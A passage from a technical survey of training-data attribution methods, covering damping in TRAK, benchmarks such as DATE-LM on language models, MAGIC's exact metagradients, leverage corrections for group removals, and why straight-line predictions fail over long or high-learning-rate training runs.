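Damping also explains why TRAK's developers found that keeping more coordinates could lower the LDS. Wang, Deng and colleagues found that this happened when the damping was too weak. Keeping more coordinates brings the curvature matrix closer to having no inverse, which makes the scores more sensitive to damping. Once they tuned the damping, more coordinates gave a higher LDS. Extra computation can therefore make an estimate worse if the user doesn't retune the damping.

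Tuning damping against the LDS requires retraining models, which attribution is meant to avoid. Wang, Deng and colleagues instead measure how unevenly the damped inverse scales different directions. For each damping value, they divide a weighted mean of the multipliers by their root mean square. This ratio is 1 if all the multipliers are equal and close to 0 if a few flat directions dominate. They choose the damping that brings the ratio's average over test examples closest to 0.5.

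In six settings, this rule generally gave a much better LDS than no damping and often came close to the best value. The threshold of 0.5 comes from experiments, not from the theory. Thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well.

### Language models and simple baselines

Evidence from language models is more mixed. Sindlinger and colleagues tested attribution methods on grammar and facts. K-FAC found the most relevant sentences for all four grammatical patterns, while TrackStar, which estimates curvature from compressed gradients, did best on facts. Gradient similarity without curvature was consistently weakest, but replacing K-FAC with the more accurate EK-FAC brought no clear improvement.

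*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods with simpler tools on practical tasks. One task was to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples mixed into 10,000 ordinary conversations used to train a model. A harder version also included safe refusals of harmful requests. Another task was to find the training examples behind a fact. The researchers had replaced names in these examples, such as Microsoft with Google, so that matching words would not identify them.

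The table shows results for Llama-3.2-1B. The unsafe-data columns give the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect, and the last column gives the share of relevant examples in the top 50.

| Method | Unsafe data | Unsafe data with refusals | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.550 | 0.302 | 0.465 |
| EK-FAC | 0.609 | 0.334 | 0.485 |
| Gradient similarity, equal lengths | 0.686 | 0.510 | 0.584 |
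| Similarity of internal representations | 0.759 | 0.597 | 0.552 |
| Keyword search | not tested | not tested | 0.236 |
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 | not tested |

EK-FAC was only slightly better than the plain dot product. On Pythia-1B, another language model, it was better in the first task (0.571 against 0.522) but slightly worse in the other two. In every comparison, scaling all gradients to the same length helped more than EK-FAC's curvature did. EK-FAC also needed too many computing resources to run on an 8-billion-parameter model.

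Gradient methods have not reliably selected better training data than random selection. Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on selected examples and tested it on MMLU, a set of exam questions. Average accuracy was 60.2% with random selection, 60.0% with LESS, a gradient method, and 62.4% with a method based on internal representations. Such tasks measure how useful the scores are, which is different from how well they predict retraining. For example, a safety classifier can be useful for finding unsafe text even though it doesn't use the trained model.

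A later benchmark suggests that curvature is not always the main problem. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each fact. In a task about made-up functions, as they raised the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, the share of correct documents found fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC. Keyword search still worked well because each function had a distinctive name.

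The loss function caused part of the problem. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss equals the gradient of the negative log-odds multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct word. If training has raised p to 0.99 for the word that states the fact, that word contributes only 1% of its log-odds gradient. Averaging over a whole document then mixes this small signal with the gradients of unrelated words.

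Yu and colleagues changed the loss to the log-odds and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens (words or parts of words) in each document. Their test had 50 documents per fact and included misleading documents that imitated the queries. Without these changes, the gradient dot product found 1% of the correct documents. The new loss alone raised this to 35%, the token limit alone raised it to 30%, and both together raised it to 100%, without any curvature estimate.

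Finding every document that states a fact differs from predicting the effect of removing one. If 50 documents teach the same fact, deleting one may change very little, and a small gradient can correctly reflect that. But the new loss also improved the retraining results of TRAK, EK-FAC and the gradient dot product by up to 4.9 times on FTRACE-TREX, an existing benchmark for tracing facts.

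## Removing more data: exact derivatives and the limits of a straight-line prediction

A better curvature estimate brings an influence function closer to the true derivative, but the function still predicts the effect of a removal with a straight line. MAGIC, by Ilyas and Engstrom, isolates the error from that straight line. It fixes the seed and the data order, then computes the metagradient, which is the exact derivative of a query's loss with respect to the weight of every training example. To predict the effect of removing a group, it adds up the members' derivatives and reverses the sign. Because MAGIC has no approximate Hessian, no mismatch with the optimizer, and no seed noise, any error beyond rounding and hardware noise is linearization error.

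### Differentiating a whole training run

*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) introduced REPLAY, the algorithm that MAGIC uses. REPLAY works backward through the states of the training run. Each state consists of the parameters and any running averages that the optimizer keeps.

1. Train the model, saving enough to recover every state later.
2. Compute how the query's loss responds to a small change in each number of the final state.
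3. Load the state and batch of the last training step. Compute how the weight of each example in that batch affected the query through this step, and add the result to the example's score.
4. Use the chain rule to work out how the query's loss responds to a small change in the state before that step.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each earlier training step, back to the first.

The toy run that moves halfway toward 10 and then halfway toward 2 goes from 0 to 5 to 3.5. The last step moves the model by −1.5, so the 2 gets a score of −1.5. The first step moves the model by 5, but the last step halves any earlier shift, so the 10 gets a score of 2.5. The method correctly predicts that removing the 10 changes the result by exactly −2.5 and that removing the 2 changes it by exactly +1.5.

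This is unrolling without the approximations. The software differentiates the update that the training code performs, so nobody has to derive a formula for each optimizer.

The difficulty is memory. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that ordinary automatic differentiation, which stores the result of every operation, would need terabytes even for a small MNIST model. REPLAY saves only a few states and recreates the others by rerunning parts of the training. For a run of 1,000 steps, it could save every hundredth state, then rerun the last 100 steps and save every tenth state, then rerun the last ten steps and save every state. After working backward through those ten, it deletes them and recreates the ten before. With T steps and k segments at each level, REPLAY stores about k × logₖ(T) states and repeats the training 1 + logₖ(T) times. In this example, it stores about 30 states instead of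 1,000 and does about as much computation as four training runs.

### Why training has to be smooth

An exact derivative is useful only if it stays roughly the same over the change being made to the data weights. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore require smooth training, in which a small change to those weights changes the derivative only slightly. Doubling a small change in an example's weight should then roughly double the effect.

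Standard training often fails this test. Engstrom and colleagues found that it frequently produced metagradients of plus or minus infinity. To measure smoothness, they trained a model three times: on the original data, with a small random change to 1,000 images, and with the same change at double strength. They checked whether doubling the change moved each parameter further in the same direction. For ResNet-9, smoothness improved when they widened the network, placed batch normalization before the nonlinear functions and scaled down the final layer's output. The smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the best ones.

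Adam also needs a change, because it divides by √v, whose slope, 1/(2√v), grows without limit as v approaches zero. Ilyas and Engstrom add a small constant under the square root. For one language model they use 10⁻⁶, which keeps the slope at or below 500.

They also found a simpler remedy, which is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point. But the scores then leave out whatever the model learned in those steps. MAGIC's results therefore apply to models trained with smoothness in mind. A developer who has already trained a model in the usual way may have to train a different one to get comparably accurate scores.

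### How well the exact derivative predicts retraining

Ilyas and Engstrom trained ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned two language models, GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and Gemma-2B on instructions. They removed random subsets of the data, retrained with the same seed and computed the LDS. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 on ResNet-9, while existing methods reached about 0.25. On Gemma-2B it scored 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance. Its score on GPT-2 was also close to 1.

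The comparison is somewhat unfair to TRAK, which averages over several trained models and so partly estimates the average effect over seeds. But seed differences cannot explain why MAGIC's scores fell as the share of data removed grew, up to 20%. MAGIC uses the same derivative for every removal, so the decline comes from extending the straight-line prediction too far.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, a later paper, measured the exact derivative again, on 500 queries and 300 retrained models per removal size. It averaged the results over ten seeds for the image classifier and four runs for the language model.

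| Model | LDS, 1% removed | LDS, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| GPT-2-style model, fine-tuned on TinyStories | 0.995 | 0.996 |

The fine-tuned model shows no decline at 5%. It trained for only 256 steps at a very low learning rate, so removing data was unlikely to move its parameters into a region with different gradients. The classifier trained for 2,000 steps from random parameters. The two settings differ in other ways too, but they show that there is no fixed percentage of removed data at which a straight-line prediction fails.

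### The cost of many queries

MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each query, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. One CIFAR-10 query took Ilyas and Engstrom 15 minutes on a single graphics processor, and TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. But their running time barely rises with the number of queries, while MAGIC would need about 125 hours for 500 queries.

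*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* reduces this computation by sharing backward passes between queries. Differentiation is linear, so a backward pass that starts from the sum of two queries' gradients returns the sum of their scores. The method runs backward passes on chosen mixtures of queries. After each one, it runs a forward pass through training to measure how strongly every query's scores overlap with the result. It then uses these overlaps to estimate the individual scores.

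The paper gives two ways to choose the mixtures. MAGE minimizes the total squared error in the scores, while SPELL is designed to give every query a good LDS. The difference matters because some queries have far larger scores than others. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries, the quarter with the largest scores accounted for 99.2% of the total squared size of the scores. With 500 backward passes, MAGE had an LDS of 0.92 on that quarter and 0.35 on the quarter with the smallest scores. SPELL had 0.76 and 0.59 on the same two quarters.

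Sharing sacrifices a lot of accuracy when passes are scarce. With 500 queries and 1% of the data removed, SPELL had these scores:

| Backward passes | LDS, CIFAR-10 | LDS, TinyStories |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (exact derivative) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

Someone who cares about only a few outputs should still run a full backward pass for each. Sharing is more useful for getting a rough picture of hundreds of queries. It doesn't reduce linearization error, because at best it recovers the exact derivative.

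### Why effects do not add up

A straight-line method assumes that the effect of removing a group is the sum of its members' effects. This assumption fails for the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, which is 4. The influence function estimates that removing the 10 changes the mean by −1.5 and that removing the 3 changes it by +0.25, so its estimate for removing both is −1.25. The mean of the remaining 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the true change is −2.5.

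Adding the true effects of single removals does not solve the problem. Removing the 10 alone changes the mean by −2 and removing the 3 alone changes it by +0.33, for a total of −1.67. But the effect of removing the 3 depends on whether the 10 is still there. The 3 is below the original mean, so removing it first raises the mean. Once the 10 has gone, the mean is 2, and removing the 3 lowers it by 0.5.

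Reducing the weight of the 10 and the 3 gradually shows where the straight line goes wrong:

| Weight of the 10 and the 3 | True mean | Straight-line prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.75 | 3.64 | 3.69 |
| 0.5 | 3.17 | 3.38 |
| 0.25 | 2.50 | 3.06 |
| 0 | 1.50 | 2.75 |

The line is accurate at first. But as the two numbers lose weight, the total weight falls, so each further reduction moves the mean more. By the end, the mean changes four times as fast as at the start.

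Different examples also interact in a training run, just as repeated uses of one example do. In the toy run with 10 and 2, the exact derivatives predict that removing both examples changes the result by −2.5 + 1.5 = −1. The actual change is −3.5, because the model stays at 0. Each score is correct for removing its example on its own, but adding them gives the wrong answer because the score of the 2 depends on where the 10 had moved the model.

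### Correcting for leverage

For linear regression with squared error, an exact correction exists. Let x be an example's features and H the sum of the curvature over all examples (earlier formulas used the average). The example's leverage is

h = xᵀ × H⁻¹ × x,

and the true effect of removing it is the influence estimate divided by 1 − h. Leverage measures how much of the curvature in an example's own direction comes from the example itself. Each of the four numbers has a leverage of ¼, so 1 − h is the same ¾ that corrected the estimate for the 10 earlier.

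Without regularization, the leverages add up to the number of parameters. With 100 parameters and 10,000 examples, the average leverage is 0.01, and the influence function's estimate is typically about 1% too small. With 5,000 parameters, the average is 0.5, and the estimate is about half the true effect even when only one example is removed.

For a group, a matrix P takes the place of h. Its entry for examples i and j is xᵢᵀ × H⁻¹ × xⱼ, so the diagonal contains the leverages and the other entries measure how much two examples overlap. If X contains the features of the removed examples and r their prediction errors (prediction minus label), the change in the parameters is

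H⁻¹ × Xᵀ × (I − P)⁻¹ × r.

Leaving out (I − P)⁻¹ gives the summed influence estimate. For the 10 and the 3, every entry of P is ¼ and r is (−6, 1). Multiplying r by (I − P)⁻¹ gives (−8.5, −1.5), whose entries sum to −10. Dividing by H = 4 gives the true change of −2.5. Correcting each number only for its own leverage ignores the overlap between them and gives −1.67 again.

Overlap matters most for near-duplicates. If a group consists of k identical copies, each with leverage h, the true effect of removing the whole group is 1/(1 − kh) times the summed influence estimate. With ten copies, each with leverage 0.09, removing one has about 1.1 times its estimated effect, but removing all ten has 10 times the summed estimate, because little of the remaining data constrains the model in that direction.

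### Groups of examples in logistic regression

In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019), Koh, Ang and colleagues tested group predictions on logistic regression, which has a convex loss but no exact leverage formula. For each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. To make the test hard, they chose many groups of related examples, such as clusters with similar features or gradients. The estimates often had large errors and were usually too small, but they ranked the groups well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99.

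They use a Newton step to split the error in two. The step starts at the trained model, computes the gradient and curvature of the loss on the remaining data, and moves to the minimum of the quadratic with that gradient and curvature. It is exact for linear regression. In the logistic regression experiments, it was close to the retrained model in most settings, so most of the influence function's error came from using the curvature of the full dataset.

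Koh and colleagues could not explain why the rankings were so good. Their theory allowed much worse rankings, and they built artificial datasets in which the influence estimate and the Newton step had opposite signs.

Leverage explains much of this. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, point out that if most examples have similar leverage, the influence function underestimates their effects by a similar factor, so the magnitudes are wrong but the order is preserved. Their method divides each example's influence by 1 − h, where h is a version of the example's leverage for logistic regression, and adds up the results. A Newton step needs a new inverse Hessian for every group, but the rescaled method needs only the original inverse and one factor per example.

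The tests covered images, emails and sound recordings, with between 0.1% and 5% of the training data removed. The rescaled estimates were much closer to the results of retraining than ordinary influence estimates were, and they usually agreed with the Newton step. On photographs of cats and dogs, the ordinary estimates ranked the groups in the wrong order because they underestimated the effect by different amounts depending on how each group was chosen. The rescaled estimates were accurate on those photographs but less accurate on the sound recordings.

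The method still ignores overlap within a group. The theory behind it assumes that different examples have nearly unrelated gradients and curvature, which is not true of near-duplicates. For the ten copies, the method would multiply the summed estimate by 1.1 instead of 10.

Later theory shows how the errors grow. In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) analyzed logistic regression on random Gaussian features, with n examples, d parameters and k random removals, where k and d are both much smaller than √n. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, they found that

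- the distance between the Newton step and the retrained model grows as k × d / n²;
- the distance between the influence estimate and the Newton step grows as √(k × d) × (k + d) / n².

The second quantity is about ten times the first when k is a hundredth of d. The advantage is smallest when k and d are similar. For the worst possible group of size k, the Newton step has a clear theoretical advantage only when d is much larger than k.

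They propose a second correction for large random groups, which multiplies the rescaled estimate by n/(n − k). Removing a random fifth of the data lowers the curvature by about a fifth, so the effect should be 1.25 times as large. In tests on simulated data and film reviews, using both corrections came close to the accuracy of a Newton step, while using only the first fell behind as the groups grew. The improvement would not show up in an LDS, because every group of the same size gets the same extra factor.

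All these corrections are for a model at the minimum of a convex loss, so a developer cannot simply apply them to MAGIC's scores for a neural network that trained for a fixed number of steps.

### Is the exact derivative the best straight line?

Ilyas and Engstrom call MAGIC near-optimal. They argue that its almost perfect scores for small removals make it, in some sense, optimal among linear predictors, and that its scores fall for larger removals because the model's true response is curved. They are right for small enough removals from a smooth training run, because no other line matches the response more closely near the full dataset, but a different line may predict large removals better.

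Suppose examples A1 and A2 teach a model the same fact and either one is enough. Example B helps slightly and C has no effect. With weights a₁, a₂ and b, the output is

1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) + 0.1 × b.

The derivative at the full dataset gives A1 and A2 scores of 0, because removing either one alone changes nothing. It gives B a score of 0.1 and C a score of 0. If we instead retrain on every possible half of the data and fit a line to the results by least squares, A1 and A2 score 0.5 each, B scores 0.1 and C scores 0.

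| Examples kept | True output | Derivative | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.33 |
| A1 or A2, with B | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.93 |
| A1 or A2, with C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| B and C | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.43 |

The derivative correctly predicts the output for five of the six halves. It is wrong for the only half in which the model fails to learn the fact, where its prediction is tied for the highest. Its LDS is 0.32, compared with 0.64 for the fitted line, and its mean squared error is three times as large. For single removals, however, the derivative predicts all four outputs exactly, while the fitted line wrongly predicts that removing A1 alone lowers the output by 0.5.

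The best line therefore depends on how much data the user plans to remove. Ilyas and Engstrom compared MAGIC with TRAK and EK-FAC, not with a line fitted to retrained models, so their results do not show that MAGIC is the best linear method at 20%. The LDS of 0.78 on CIFAR-10 at 5% leaves room for improvement, but a different line might not do better. Fitting a line would also require retraining many models, because CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, each with a score to estimate, and each retrained model provides only one measurement per query.

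Which examples are removed matters as much as how many. A random 1% of a large dataset rarely contains every example that teaches a particular fact, so the usual tests seldom include the case where the derivative fails here. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) similarly argues that adding up individual effects may work for random deletions but fail for many closely related examples, such as all the works of one artist. More computation cannot remove this error as long as the prediction remains a straight line.

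### Adding curved terms

Gunn's alternative is to include higher derivatives with respect to the data weights. The second derivatives describe how pairs of examples interact, the third derivatives describe triples, and so on. For removing the 10 and the 3 from the four numbers, the predictions improve with each order:

| Highest derivative used | Predicted change in the mean |
|---|---|
| First | −1.25 |
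| Second | −1.88 |
| Third | −2.19 |
| Fourth | −2.34 |
| True change | −2.50 |

Each further order halves the remaining error. In the example with A1 and A2, the second derivative captures the whole interaction, so two orders give the exact answer.

Storing the higher derivatives is impractical, since CIFAR-10 has 2.5 billion ordered pairs of training images. Gunn's method instead picks random directions in the space of data weights. For each direction, it runs training with short polynomials in place of ordinary numbers, and their coefficients give the derivatives up to a chosen order. To predict a deletion's effect, it combines these derivatives according to how closely each direction matches the deleted set. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many directions.

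The method stores the information about the trained parameters and applies it to any query later, whereas MAGIC needs to know the query in advance. It has a proven error bound if the higher derivatives shrink fast enough, a condition Gunn calls stability.

The evidence for stability in real training is still limited, because Gunn tested it only in a minimal set of experiments with microgpt, a very small language model. Large removals are also harder to predict, because the bound on the variance of the order-r term contains the number of deleted examples raised to the power r. Predicting the removal of 10,000 images, a fifth of CIFAR-10, would therefore require the higher derivatives to shrink much faster than predicting the removal of ten would.

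## Long runs and high learning rates: where following the training steps stops working

A straight-line prediction can fail even when only one example is removed, because every later training step can shrink or enlarge both the effect of the removal and any error in the estimate.

### How later steps shrink or enlarge a change

In the SGD formula, each step with learning rate η multiplies a small shift by 1 − ηh in a direction with curvature h, so negative curvature makes the shift grow. If h is positive, the shift still grows when η is more than 2/h, because each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than it started.

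A loss with a single parameter can have both stable and unstable regions. The loss ¼(θ² − 1)² has minima at θ = 1 and θ = −1, with a hump between them at θ = 0. The curvature is −1 at the top of the hump and 2 at each minimum. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step therefore multiplies a small shift in θ by 1.1 near the top of the hump and by 0.8 near a minimum.

Suppose the model is at 0.01 after its first batch, but leaving out one example would have put it at −0.01. The table compares the true shift with the shift the exact derivative predicts.

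| Later steps | Model with the example | Model without it | True shift | Predicted shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 20 | 0.067 | −0.067 | −0.134 | −0.134 |
| 40 | 0.417 | −0.417 | −0.83 | −0.71 |
| 50 | 0.78 | −0.78 | −1.56 | −0.67 |
| 100 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 | 0.00 |

For the first 20 steps, the shift grows nearly sevenfold and the prediction remains close to it. The two models then settle at different lowest points. The derivative is calculated only along the original model's path, which ends in a region where small shifts shrink toward zero, so the predicted effect falls to zero. That prediction would be correct for an example whose removal moved the model only from 0.01 to 0.005, because both runs would end at 1.

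Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved that if training settles at a minimum, the derivative converges to the influence function at a rate that depends on the smallest nonzero curvature. Longer training then makes the influence function more accurate. But the result describes the response to a very small change in the data, so it doesn't cover a removal that sends the model to a different minimum.

With many parameters, the multipliers are matrices, and the derivative depends on their product. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) explains that this product grows exponentially if the matrices' largest eigenvalues are typically above 1 and vanishes if they are below 1.

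They illustrate the result with the function 0.1 × sin(wx/π) + (x/10)² + 0.1, a shallow bowl covered in ripples. If w is 314, the ripples extend only 0.1 above and below the bowl, but their slope reaches 10. Where the slope is 10, the derivative predicts that moving x by 1 will change the function by 10, but near the bottom of the bowl the real change is at most about 0.2. The derivative is exact but useless for predicting the effect of moving x that far.

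Metz and colleagues found similar ripples when they trained small networks with a learned optimizer, another small network that chooses each update. Over a few steps, the training loss changed smoothly with the optimizer's settings. Over many steps, it became jagged in some directions, although the computation involved no randomness. Averaging the loss over small random changes to the settings made it smooth again.

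### Where the error came from in AdamW runs

Deng and colleagues measured how learning rate and run length affect AdamW-influence, their version of unrolling for AdamW. For each deleted example, they split the error of the older SGD formula into three parts:

- Optimizer mismatch is the SGD formula's error minus the error of AdamW-influence.
- Update-estimation error is the gap between the true and estimated parameter shifts, multiplied by the gradient of the query's loss.
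- The residual is whatever remains.

Suppose deleting an example raises the query's loss by 10 units, while the SGD formula predicts 2 and AdamW-influence predicts 7. The errors are 8 and 3, so optimizer mismatch accounts for 5 of the SGD formula's 8 units of error. If error in the estimated parameter shift accounts for another 2.8, then 0.2 remains.

In a perceptron trained on MNIST, update-estimation error made up the great majority of AdamW-influence's remaining error, and the residual was small at all three learning rates. Deng and colleagues attribute the update-estimation error to the straight-line approximation, but their measurement includes every error in the estimated shift, such as those from replacing the Hessian with an average of gradient products and, in their convolutional network (CNN), from ignoring randomly masked parameters.

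The residual is also a mixture, containing both the curvature of the query's loss and some hardware noise. Noise that alters the retrained parameters counts instead as update-estimation error, because it changes the "true" shift. Hardware noise could therefore be large even when the residual is small.

Deng and colleagues then varied the learning rate and compared examples from different points in training. The estimated parameter shifts were less accurate at higher learning rates and for examples followed by more training steps. For batches used near the end of training, AdamW-influence ranked the examples within each batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates.

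Although these runs lasted only 78 steps, the accuracy of the estimates depended heavily on the learning rate. For the perceptron, the rank correlation between predicted and true effects rose from 0.043 at a learning rate of 10⁻² to 0.948 at 10⁻⁶. For the CNN, it rose from 0.048 to 0.767.

The CNN results also show that a lower learning rate does not remove every error. When Deng and colleagues trained the CNN with SGD and used the matching SGD formula, the correlation peaked at 0.808 at a learning rate of 10⁻³, then dropped to about 0.6 at all lower rates. The straight-line error should have kept shrinking, so something else must have limited the accuracy. It may have been gradient compression. It may also have been rounding, since removing an example has a tiny effect at such low learning rates.

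Their GPT-2 experiments show how learning rate and run length interact. The table gives the rank correlations for AdamW-influence on passages of 256 tokens. Doubling the number of passages doubled the number of steps.

| Learning rate | 48 steps | 96 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.672 | 0.327 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.787 | 0.471 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.810 | 0.785 |

The longer run halved the correlation at the highest learning rate but barely affected it at the lowest.

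### Estimating the error of each score

Deng and colleagues also derived an error proxy, which estimates the size of each score's error from the recorded run, without any retraining. At each step, the error added to parameter i is roughly proportional to

η × [‖d‖² / √v̂ᵢ + (H × d)ᵢ² / v̂ᵢ],

where d is the estimated shift in the parameters, H is the Hessian and v̂ᵢ is Adam's running average of squared gradients for that parameter. The first term arises because the curvature changes as the parameters move. The second arises because Adam divides by the square root of v̂. Both terms contain the square of the shift, so doubling the shift quadruples the expected error.

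In the full derivation, later steps multiply these errors just as they multiply the shift. Deng and colleagues tested a version that leaves out this multiplication and only adds up the errors. They calculated it for 4,992 examples in each of four settings (two networks, each at two learning rates). Its rank correlation with the true error in the parameter shift was between 0.83 and 0.89.

Simple addition may be adequate over 78 steps, but it would miss most of the growth in a run of many thousands. Some of the correlation may also come from timing, because the test pooled examples from the whole run, and those used early have more steps to accumulate error. The proxy doesn't show whether a score is too high or too low, so it can't be used to correct it, but it could help a developer choose which scores to check by retraining.

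### Exact derivatives in a run of 30,518 steps

Most training runs are far longer than these. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested MAGIC's exact derivatives on GPT-2-style language models of 86 million and 152 million parameters, which they trained from scratch. Half of the training data was web text and half was arithmetic in four formats: worked examples, single facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, descriptions in words, and short code snippets.

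The training data included problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. The test had 200 add-then-multiply problems, such as taking 7, adding 45 and multiplying by 3. The main 152M model solved all 200 after a third of its training.

The 86M model trained for 30,518 steps. The vector of sensitivities that MAGIC carries backward through training grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, which is enough to exceed the range of ordinary 32-bit numbers, whose largest value is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A value that starts at 1 and grows by 0.5% a step passes that limit after

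ln(3.4 × 10³⁸) / ln(1.005) ≈ 88.7 / 0.00499 ≈ 17,800 steps.

At 0.4% growth per step, overflow takes about 22,200 steps. Because the calculation works backward from the end of training, overflow makes the scores of the earliest examples unusable. By this arithmetic, it should affect the first 27% to 42% of the run. Lee and colleagues found that 44.7% of the scores in one run and 25.3% in another were not finite numbers.

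Using 64-bit numbers would postpone the overflow to about 142,000 steps, but the scores would still be meaningless. The largest finite score was already 5.5 × 10³⁰, an absurd prediction for a change in loss.

Lee and colleagues instead clipped the vector during the backward pass, which left the trained model unchanged. Every score was then finite, but the LDS was only 0.217 with one seed and 0.168 with another. Clipping at one step also shrinks the scores of all earlier examples relative to later ones, so the result is no longer the exact derivative.

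Each of these two tests used only 12 retraining subsets, so a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7 could plausibly produce a result of 0.217. The tests therefore rule out near-perfect predictions but cannot distinguish useless scores from moderately useful ones.

### Accurate scores in short windows

The same method worked well over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues trained saved versions of the 152M model for another 100 steps each on new data and scored only the data used in those steps. They then repeated each 100-step run 48 times, leaving out a random 1% of the text blocks each time. The table shows the results for eight queries.

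| Problems solved at the start of the window | Median LDS | Range across queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 200 | 0.991 | 0.980–0.995 |
| 17 of 200 | 0.863 | 0.777–0.960 |
| 89 of 200 | 0.992 | 0.983–0.996 |
| 174 of 200 | 0.991 | 0.985–0.994 |

For comparison, they also scored the blocks by multiplying each block's gradient by the query's gradient at the start of the window. On six windows across the two model sizes, this gave an LDS between −0.08 and 0.21, while MAGIC's LDS was between 0.57 and 0.99. Following the individual steps therefore matters even in a short window.

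Tests on the 86M model show where the accuracy breaks down:

| Text blocks per step | Steps | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 25 | 0.97–0.99 |
| 128 | 100 | 0.85 |
| 256 | 100 | 0.57–0.94 |
| 256 | 200 | 0.28 |
| 256 | 400 | −0.08 |

These results do not fully separate the effects of window length and batch size. All the windows with 512 blocks per step lasted only 25 steps, and Lee and colleagues did not run the 100-step version needed for a direct comparison. A window with 64 blocks per step had an LDS of just 0.08, but for a fixed amount of data, smaller batches also mean more steps. The three rows with 256 blocks are the clearest evidence that length matters, although the longer windows also used more data or more passes over it.

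At 400 steps, the numbers should still be far from overflowing, because growth of 0.5% per step would enlarge the vector only about sevenfold. If the vector grew at a similar rate in the windows and the full run, the predictions failed long before overflow, so preventing overflow could not have been enough to fix them.

Even an accurate window score is specific to the training settings used in that window. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks in windows that differed only in batch size, optimizer or damping, the rank correlations between the scores were between −0.01 and 0.09. A developer who changes any of these settings cannot assume that the same blocks will still be the most helpful.

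### Runs that separate after one weight changes

The toy model with two lowest points ended up in different places after a small early shift. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found the same behavior in real networks. They trained a ResNet-20 image classifier on CIFAR-10, copied it partway through, slightly changed the copy's weights and trained both networks on identical batches. They then measured the loss along the straight line between the two networks' final weights. A rise in loss along that line means the networks have settled in separate low-loss regions.

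At the very start of training, changing a single weight was enough to lead the runs to separate regions. The network became much more stable within the first 0.5% of training, or about 125 steps. After half of training, only very large changes, about a tenth the size of the initial weights, still had this effect.

Reordering the copy's neurons to match the original's did not bring the two networks closer in this sense. They also processed images differently, so they probably had not learned the same function with their neurons arranged differently.

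Removing an example from an early batch usually changes many weights. In a network this sensitive, deleting almost any early example could lead to a different solution. The resulting change in the query's loss would be real for that run, but a derivative taken along the original training run could not predict it. However, Kwok and colleagues did not measure the effect of deleting examples, and two different solutions can still give similar answers to a particular query.

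They also found that the distance between the two sets of weights did not grow exponentially and was nearly the same whatever the size of the initial change. In a straight-line prediction, doubling the initial change would double the distance.

The exponential growth that Schioppa and colleagues measured may reflect a different setup. They started from partly trained models, kept the extra weight on their chosen examples at every step, and plotted the distance against the sum of the learning rates instead of the number of steps. Both patterns can also occur in one run, as in the toy model, where the shift grows exponentially near the hump and then levels off at 2. Even the growth that Schioppa and colleagues measured did not match a straight-line prediction, because its rate depended on how much extra weight the examples had.

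Fine-tuned models were generally more stable than models trained from scratch, but more pretraining did not always make them more stable. For some language tasks, the BERT model with the most pretraining was the least stable during fine-tuning. Kwok and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned OLMo, a larger language model, on school mathematics problems. Starting from a pretrained model therefore doesn't guarantee that a straight-line prediction will be accurate.

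### What the remedies leave unanswered about early data

Short windows are the most reliable remedy, but they measure something narrower. In Lee and colleagues' windows, data used before the saved checkpoint gets no score. They also used new data, larger batches and a constant learning rate, so the scores describe a short continuation of the run, not the run that produced the finished model.

The early data that a window leaves out can matter a lot. Lee and colleagues trained one 86M-parameter model on web text and another on code, then trained both on the same 800 steps of arithmetic. The model that started with code solved 130 of the 200 test problems, while the other solved 26. Estimates from windows within the two arithmetic phases had an LDS of 0.995 and 0.996, but they could not be used to identify which pieces of code had helped.

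A window can also be too short. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) used exact derivatives to learn how much weight to give each training example for a reward model, which scores other models' responses. They divided some training runs into 10 or 20 segments and adjusted the examples' weights after each one. The results were significantly worse when each segment lasted only one step or a few steps.

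With longer segments, the learned weights lowered the reward model's test loss from 0.663 to 0.557 on questions about science, mathematics and coding. But each derivative measured an example's effect at the end of its own segment, so an early example that helps at first and does harm later would still look helpful. Good results from such weights therefore do not show that the weights predict the effect of removing early data from the whole run.

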